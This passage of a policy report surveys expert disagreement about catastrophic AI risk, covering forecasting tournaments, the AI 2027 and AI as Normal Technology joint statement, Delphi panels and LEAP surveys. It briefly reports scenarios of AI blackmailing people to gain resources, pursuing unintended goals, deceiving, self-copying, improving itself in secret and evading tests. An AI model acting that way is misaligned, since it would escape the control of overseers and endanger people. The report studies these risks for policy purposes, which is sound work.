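For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' top crux was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would raise the chance of extinction from AI to at least 5%. The concerned participants' top crux was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of existential catastrophe. If the researchers did so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

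Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference. They think participants assumed that if people they trusted had changed their minds, they must have seen important new evidence. Either way, officials who hope to wait for experts to agree have a problem, because experts on one side may change their minds without persuading the other.

Several subjects that often come up in policy debates turned out to be useless as cruxes. In both groups, the answers to six of the questions would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk. One of the six was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year. Another was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deploying them. This question made no difference even though the concerned group gave the rule an 80% chance by 2030 and the sceptics gave it 10%.

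Events before 2030 could still reduce the disagreement, despite the low scores. Participants judged one question at a time, and several surprises together could have a much larger effect than any single one. Their answers were also unstable. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant expected to raise their risk estimate to 37% if AI caused two deadly incidents, the second worse than the first. When the organisers asked participants to spend about an hour on the question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

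Many participants in the concerned group expected that particular new policies would hardly affect their estimates, but during the same two months several of them lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to pay attention. People may be bad at predicting what would change their minds.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The sides were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider range of harms and a longer period. The harms were extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, or a drop in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The median answers were:

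| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(The periods do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

The longer period accounts for only part of this agreement. The two groups' estimates for the wider set of harms by 2100 already differed by a factor of less than five, while their estimates for existential catastrophe by then differed by a factor of well over a hundred. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned group, 4% against 2%, that people misusing AI would cause a large drop in well-being by 2100. The two groups disagreed most about whether an AI would deliberately kill everyone this century. The concerned group's median was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

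Both groups expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 it would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never".

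The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as with self-driving cars, where the last difficulties have taken years to solve. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Society might also choose not to deploy powerful systems, or find them too expensive. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 4%. Concerned participants replied that an AI could pay or blackmail people to act for it, and that systems able to do research would speed up the development of better ones.

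Nobody has shown skill at forecasting centuries ahead, and most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions settled within two years. The thousand-year figures are therefore poor evidence of the risk, but they show that these sceptics took the danger seriously. For policy, the main difference between them and the concerned group was how much time they thought was left. An official who believes the danger is centuries away has much less reason to hurry.

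### Different ways of reasoning

Some of the remaining disagreement seems to have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually turn out wrong. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned thought it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something more intelligent.

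One concerned participant described the contrast as one between "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four independent failures, each with a 20% chance. The risk is then 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Now suppose that survival requires four independent successes, each with an 80% chance. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the risk is about 59%. Each step has a 20% chance of failure in both calculations, but the second risk is more than 300 times the first because it assumes that any one failure would cause a catastrophe, rather than all four being needed.

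This may be the most important source of the dispute, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure it. They inferred it from the participants' written comments and from the disagreement that their other explanations did not account for. They suggest that professional training, personality and social incentives may contribute, but they did not test any of these. If they are right, more facts about AI will help less than officials might hope, because the two sides will continue to disagree about which facts are relevant.

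### Whether 1% and 25% call for the same policy

One sceptic questioned whether the numbers should affect policy at all, seeing "no difference in the policy response" between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high. These figures were close to the groups' own estimates. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, and the median concerned participant gave 32%.

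The argument works well for measures with small downsides. If a reporting rule is justified when the risk is 1%, it is also justified at 25%. The argument works less well for something like a long halt to AI development, which could be justified at 25% but not at 1%. The remark also came from one person, and the organisers did not ask the two groups which policies they supported.

It is also hard to tell how much the probabilities matter to politicians. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that people at congressional hearings and similar events assume the risk from AI is large enough to discuss, but rarely state their starting estimate. A legislator who opposes a bill because experts disagree might still oppose it if the estimated risk were 25%.

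### A public event that moved newcomers

An hour at a public lecture changed some people's views more than eight weeks of debate changed the sceptics' views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Soares is also one of the five researchers named in the concerned group's top crux. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

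About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. The effect depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
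|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity did not predict people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar people gave higher estimates, and they had also gained the most confidence in their answers. Because the better-informed people had not been more worried to begin with, the newcomers were not simply catching up with them.

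This fits the 2023 result. People who already know the arguments have little to learn from hearing them again, and the forecasters knew them by the end. But the two studies differed in balance as well as audience. The Harvard event had one invited speaker, who argued for one side, while the collaboration had equal numbers on both sides. A speaker who thought the risk was exaggerated might have moved the same newcomers the other way.

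The Harvard study has serious weaknesses of its own. Its two authors were the speaker and the moderator, and there was no comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The answers came in broad bands, so someone who went from 59% to 61% counted as having moved 20 points. The drop among the experts came from two people. The survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, when a persuasive talk could have changed how much people thought they had known.

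Many legislators probably resemble the newcomers more than the forecasters, and may be easier to persuade than experts. It is unclear whether one conversation would still affect their views by the time of a vote, because the Harvard audience answered the second survey at the event and the study did not follow up with them.

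## The joint statement by the authors of "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" gave rival accounts of AI's future in April 2025, and by November people from both sides had signed a list of eleven points on which they agreed. Unlike the 2023 adversarial collaboration, this exercise had no scoring or fixed procedure, but it covered policy as well as forecasts.

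### The two essays

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the essay, which is written as a dated story. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates most of its own research by mid-2027, making its progress ten times faster. By the end of that year there is a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, and its goals are not the ones its developers intended. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that so much detail makes any one story less likely to come true, but gives people specific hypotheses to examine. The story's date was also earlier than the team's central estimate.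 According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but 2027 remained the single most likely year.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a very different view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They argue that after a new method is invented, companies still have to build products from it, and organisations have to change how they work before the products make much difference. Electric generators hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI with fairly ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.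 They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does disastrous things that neither its developer nor its user intended, by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

### From a failed search to a joint text

By July 2025 members of the two teams had debated each other several times. That month the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Kapoor attended, along with Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher. They tried to find near-term questions on which the two sides held strong and opposite views, and were surprised to find none.

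Carlini then wrote a draft based on conversations with both teams, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. The magazine Asterisk published it on its blog in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

This procedure favours agreement, since the signatories will cut or hedge any claim that one of them cannot accept. But the finding fits earlier evidence from the 2022 tournament, in which the people most and least concerned about AI also made similar forecasts on most short-run questions.

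### The shared forecasts

Five of the eleven points are forecasts. Several depend on the term "strong AGI", which the signatories used for systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply.

The signatories agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Until then, they expected that people whose tasks are automated would probably be able to move to other tasks, and that AI research would speed up, but not dramatically. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrives within the next decade, things will not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed. The signatories expected AI to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) within a few years, but they would not be very surprised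 if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would be at least as important as the internet.

The two sides had different reasons for expecting no strong AGI before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was a long way off. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agreed "only barely", with median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. In April their medians had been 2028, 2031 and 2031, so the two sides agreed partly because these three had recently moved their forecasts later.

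### The shared policies

The sixth point is partly a judgement about the facts. The signatories agreed that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, and that systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss. They therefore supported more alignment research, but warned against relying on alignment as the last line of defence. The remaining five points are about policy, and one of them covers several measures:

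| Subject | What both sides supported |
|---|---|
| Transparency | A requirement that developers of frontier AI disclose their safety measures, and detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe |
| Independent audits | Regular safety evaluations by independent auditors, both during training and at the end of it |
| Whistleblowers and researchers | Stronger protection for whistleblowers, and safe harbours for independent safety researchers |
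| Government expertise | Technical staff who can track AI's progress and use, and a government role in evaluating models, especially where national security is involved |
| Critical systems | No autonomous control by current AI over critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decisions |
| Secret self-improvement | Governments that watch for rapid, secret gains in capability, and a quick flow of information from companies to the public about capabilities, safety methods and incidents |
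| Wider use | Gradual spread of AI through the economy, which brings benefits and teaches people about the risks |

Most of this is process regulation. Only the disclosure requirement and the limit on critical systems read like binding rules, and no item sets a threshold, deadline or penalty. Legislators would still have to decide which companies to cover and what to do when one breaks the rules.

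Most of the agreement in the joint statement probably existed before it was written. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in April that transparency was "unconditionally helpful", whichever view of AI turned out to be right. They thought experts were unlikely to reach consensus, because evidence may never reconcile the two camps' ways of reasoning, and they wanted policies that would work without consensus.

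They did not think every policy could pass that test. Restricting access to powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power in a few companies, which they consider a greater danger if AI is a normal technology. Encouraging open models would spread that power but might make a superintelligence harder to contain. The joint statement recommends neither, so a government that adopted the whole list would still have to choose between them.

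### What stayed in dispute

Narayanan and Kapoor regard alignment as one helpful safeguard among several. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems, but expect the other safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman. They think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI.

This stems from a dispute about what limits AI progress. Four months before the statement, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identified the key disagreement as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Kokotajlo's team expects this to lead to very rapid gains. Narayanan and Kapoor think the outside world will limit the pace, because a system can't learn to drive or test an economic policy without real-world feedback. They think companies can't collect that feedback quickly because mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving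 cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop.

The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive within months, so the delay shows only that present systems need too much data, which could change. Teenagers, however, have already had about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. The project also said that AI companies would be the first to use AI for research, and that slow adoption by hospitals or courts would not hold them back. This is a good reply about research inside a laboratory, but it is less convincing about the rest of the economy changing at the same speed.

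The two sides also read benchmark scores differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think benchmarks are poor measures of real work, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's team accepts the gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller.

### How the forecasts compare with 2026

The benchmark forecast has done well. The signatories thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore the best humans even on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. When the test launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

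Some evidence also supports the forecast that AI would remain unreliable at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants.

The forecast about science has done much worse. The signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to "independently discover new science". In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a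 wave of AI results. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed within a year of publication and more than two years before early 2029.

The signatories did not restrict their forecast to experimental work or exclude mathematics, though one could defend the forecast by reading it that narrowly. A computer can check a proof, whereas most sciences need experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor had always stressed that experiments are slow. Open-ended research also remains difficult for AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that when AI agents attempted such research on AI itself, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected their papers.

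Their agreement about strong AGI has weakened too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. At the top of that range, something close to strong AGI is more likely than not to arrive before 2028, whereas the joint statement said strong AGI probably would not exist by then.

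Agreement between opponents is weak evidence that a forecast is accurate. People with opposite theories can make the same mistake, as when both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The agreed policies are less vulnerable to such errors because the case for audits or whistleblower protection does not depend on AI being slow to make discoveries.

### Long-run beliefs and the promised metrics

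The signatories' later writing shows little convergence on the long run, though nobody measured their beliefs before and after the exercise. In September 2025, between the workshop and the statement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) devoted a section to why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* was hard to find. The following July, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argued that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

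On 10 November 2026 both sides published new positions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation and repeated that human and organisational change would limit how quickly AI has effects. But they made measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, which they had discussed only briefly in 2025, the first item on the organisation's research agenda. Lifland and colleagues said that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

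Kokotajlo's team has changed its dates several times, but it attributes the changes to new evidence and better modelling. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* because AI was improving at programming faster than they expected. The November change came mainly from a METR report, which implied that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. The team's model had given that less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's more aggressive assumptions.

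The joint statement ended with a promise to develop metrics that would show early which of the two futures was coming. No joint metrics seem to have appeared by December 2026. The closest thing is CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, realistic tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first experiment, in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it on the App Store. The agent made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them. Eighteen people wrote the paper, and none of them co-wrote *AI 2027*.

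The AI Futures Project has relied on other measures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, how much it speeds up software engineers, and company revenue. By November the two approaches seemed to conflict, since METR found that AI was accelerating research while the CRUX reviewers rejected research by AI agents. Both findings can be correct, because a tool may greatly speed up researchers without being able to replace them. A shared metric could settle the disagreement only if the two sides agreed in advance which kind of result counts.

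### The proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it announced as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments act to delay it by ten years. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries, in which several companies in several countries advance slowly. Developers would disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

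The disclosure rules build on what the two sides agree on, but the slowdown goes well beyond it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In November 2026 they and Bommasani also criticised people who treat slower capability gains as the main way to keep society safe. The two sides' disagreement about the danger affects the case for a ten-year delay far more than the case for an audit.

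Officials have shown more interest in one side's work than in the joint statement. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. There is no similar sign that any official has used the list of agreed points. California had enacted some of the same measures before the list came out.

One reader commented under the statement that it removed "ammunition" from people who treat lack of agreement as a reason to abandon caution. That seems right for the listed policies, because officials can no longer say that the two camps disagree about them. Someone who opposes audits because of their cost could still object.

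### RAND's search for common goals

In March 2026, Predd, Baker and colleagues wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* for RAND, an American policy research organisation, to try to turn a polarised debate into work on concrete strategies. They argue that humanity can realise AI's benefits only if people can live alongside AI while keeping meaningful agency, and international security is stable enough for rivals to make that possible.

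Kokotajlo and Narayanan could probably both accept those goals and still disagree about whether stability requires a slowdown. The paper also gives less evidence of what opponents will accept, because it is a proposal by five writers, whereas people from opposing camps negotiated the joint statement. A legislator drafting a bill would get more help from the list in Asterisk, which names specific measures that both sides have endorsed.

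## Delphi studies and a standing panel of forecasters

In the tournament, the adversarial collaboration and the joint statement, people with different views argued with each other. A Delphi study instead keeps experts apart and surveys them in rounds. They answer privately, see the group's answers, and may then revise their own.

### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method for military forecasting. According to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023), its premise is that a hand-picked group of anonymous experts should move towards a consensus if organisers ask them the same questions several times and share the answers among them. Policymakers can then use that consensus as evidence.

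In the first round of a Delphi study, each expert gives a rating or estimate, usually with reasons. The organisers summarise the answers, for instance in a chart of how many people chose each option, and remove the names from the comments. The experts read the summary and comments, then answer again. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the organisers apply a rule for what counts as consensus.

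The Delphi process can produce real agreement. Two experts may differ in the first round only because they understood a term differently, and the comments can reveal that. An expert may also learn of evidence from another field. Because the comments are anonymous, a famous professor's opinion has no more weight than a junior researcher's.

Answers can also converge when nobody has learned anything. An expert who sees that most of the panel chose 4 may change their own answer from 2 to 3 just to avoid standing out. If people with unusual views drop out, the spread narrows although no one has changed their mind. A loose definition of consensus can also make a divided panel look united. To judge whether agreement is real, a reader needs to know how much the same people's answers varied in each round, and why some of them changed their answers.

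### The 272-expert study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a study that ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

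For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert might put 20 points on minor harm, 50 on substantial, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. They did this once on the assumption that nobody added new safeguards against AI risks, and again on the assumption that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm were:

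| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals or values | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even with pragmatic safeguards, all 24 stayed above 5%.

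These figures are less alarming than they look because the study defined catastrophe broadly, to include more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a global loss of privacy. The 2022 tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths, and its median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, argues that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years intolerable. But the frameworks that the full paper cites are for dam safety, where the main concern is drowning, while the Delphi study could count financial loss alone as a catastrophe.

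The percentages are also averages, which a worried minority can pull up. If nine in ten experts put the chance of catastrophe from a risk at 2% and the rest put it at 50%, the average would be nearly 7%. The panel may have been unusually worried, as the paper acknowledges, because people could nominate themselves and only 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey.

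The paper gives the panel's final distributions of harm but does not compare the spread in the first and third rounds, so it is unclear whether the spread narrowed. It reports that most experts' typical estimate was close to "substantial" harm, but that they still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. In later rounds, the organisers filled in people's previous answers, which saved time but probably encouraged them to keep those answers. The paper suggests that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not, although the 2023 attempt hardly changed the sceptics' views.

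The panel agreed more about who should act. Its members rated how responsible different groups are for dealing with each risk, on a scale up to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was 4 or 5, and ratings for governments, regulators and standards bodies were similar. A rating counted as a consensus in the study if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it (the supplement gives 50% instead of 60%).

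Extreme ratings reach consensus more easily under this rule. A median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose 5, so the second condition is met or nearly met. That may partly explain why, when experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, 81% of the items with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Still, the experts could agree that developers and governments should do most of the work without agreeing on the chance of catastrophe. The study did not collect their views on which measures would be effective.

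### Two studies of policy

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to judge how desirable and feasible 11 categories of law and policy were, over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. Mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

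By the final round, the panel was more sceptical that most of the measures were feasible. Its members may still have been as divided as before, since RAND's summary of the study gives no figures for the spread of opinion. The experts may have been responding to each other's arguments, but a new US administration also took office during those two months and may have changed what seemed politically possible.

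*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a European study from mid-2024 that used a "Policy Delphi", a version of the method that maps disagreement instead of trying to reduce it. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both. The second round had different questions, and participants received only a general account of the earlier results. The study therefore could not measure whether the spread of answers narrowed.

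Ojanen and colleagues counted the share of answers that fell on two neighbouring points of a five-point scale, and called anything above 80% a high consensus. One question was whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models over safety concerns in the next few years. It reached 82%, but half of those answers were "unlikely" and half were neutral, so those respondents agreed on little beyond not expecting the restrictions.

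Similar ratings could also hide different worries from officials who saw only the numbers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the panel's average rating of the risks from AI over the next two decades was 3.95, with a standard deviation of only 0.65. But in the written comments, some panelists were concerned about nearer-term harm to society and others about existential risk.

The Europeans were also pessimistic about what was feasible. While 86% thought strong global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, only 28% thought it likely. But 80% disagreed with continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, whereas the American panel ranked voluntary standards among the best options. The difference may come from the wording, since the Americans were also judging what was feasible in the United States, or from the choice of experts, since the European panel had only two industry members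 in the first round and one in the second. Officials who want expert support for either voluntary or binding rules can find a panel that seems to provide it.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to track people's beliefs about AI without trying to reconcile them. It surveys over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public every month, and plans to continue through 2028. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy among the experts. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute can score many of the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

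The experts disagreed widely in the first three surveys. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Profession explained little of the disagreement. The institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, and found statistically significant differences in 32, compared with the 20 or so that chance alone would produce.

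Forecasts can vary because experts have different central estimates, or because each expert is unsure of their own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation to each. The standard formula for separating them is:

total variance = variance between experts' central estimates + average variance within each expert's forecast

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours in 2030 and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each central estimate is 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between the experts is 100. The variance within each forecast is also 100, so the combined forecast has a total variance of 200. If both experts then settled on 20% but remained as unsure as before, the total variance would fall to 100, and the standard deviation would fall from about 14 points to 10.

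In this example, complete agreement narrows the range an official has to plan for by less than a third. The range might narrow further if experts agreed because they had found better evidence, which could also make them surer of their own forecasts, but not if they had merely moved towards the middle. The finding comes from questions about AI's progress and effects on society, so the proportions could differ for catastrophic risk.

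### The correction to the 2025 report

LEAP's first report misstated the answer to one of its best-known questions. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for what had happened by the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid". The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

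In November 2025, readers pointed out that a scenario can be the best match of the three without describing the world accurately, and that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, but so might one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first expert sees no chance of a majority for "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. The institute corrected the wording in its report and its announcement.

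The mistake affected one question out of many. But people quote figures like "a 23% chance of rapid progress" in policy debates, and the survey had not measured that chance.

### The 2026 forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of a LEAP survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

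The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. Experts answered for two different worlds. In one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Their medians were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
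|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. The LEAP experts' median estimates for slow and rapid progress differ by almost as much, so beliefs about the speed of progress could explain part of the 2022 disagreement. They cannot explain all of it, because the two groups' forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive were only 14 years apart.

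The LEAP experts gave a slightly lower figure than the AI experts did in 2022, even though only the LEAP experts assumed rapid progress. The difference may be due to how the experts were chosen. LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism.

Some forecasters doubted that a disaster would reach the 10% threshold because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. Like the participants who became less worried in 2023, they relied on governments to act. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

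### Experts and superforecasters in 2026

In LEAP's first surveys, superforecasters mostly agreed with experts, and expected slightly less progress where they differed. By spring 2026 they were ahead on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May, and the table combines its results with the harm forecast:

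| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
| When most panelists will agree that AGI exists, supposing they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and the rise of humans is 10 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Chance of a major harm event by 2050 | 62% | 70% |
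| Share who expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% |

Superforecasters had also changed their minds more than experts. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average on the impact scale rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. Nobody had arranged a debate between the two groups, so the most likely cause is what they had seen AI do in those nine months. The two groups now differ little on AI's capabilities, and on some questions experts have replaced superforecasters as the more cautious group.

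We can infer less from that about catastrophe. The institute's account of its risk survey gives only the experts' median estimates for a catastrophe, so it does not show whether superforecasters still think one much less likely. The two sides of the 2023 collaboration agreed about how capable AI would become by 2100 but disagreed about the danger. Superforecasters may now expect powerful AI sooner and still think people will keep it under control.

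## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Surveys such as LEAP collect the views of individual experts. Governments have also commissioned consensus-style reports, in which many experts jointly state what they know, what they dispute and what nobody yet knows. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and has appeared in three versions. A United Nations (UN) panel of 40 experts published its first report in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

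### Who controls the safety report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union, the UN and the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The British government commissioned Bengio to lead it and published its rules in the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

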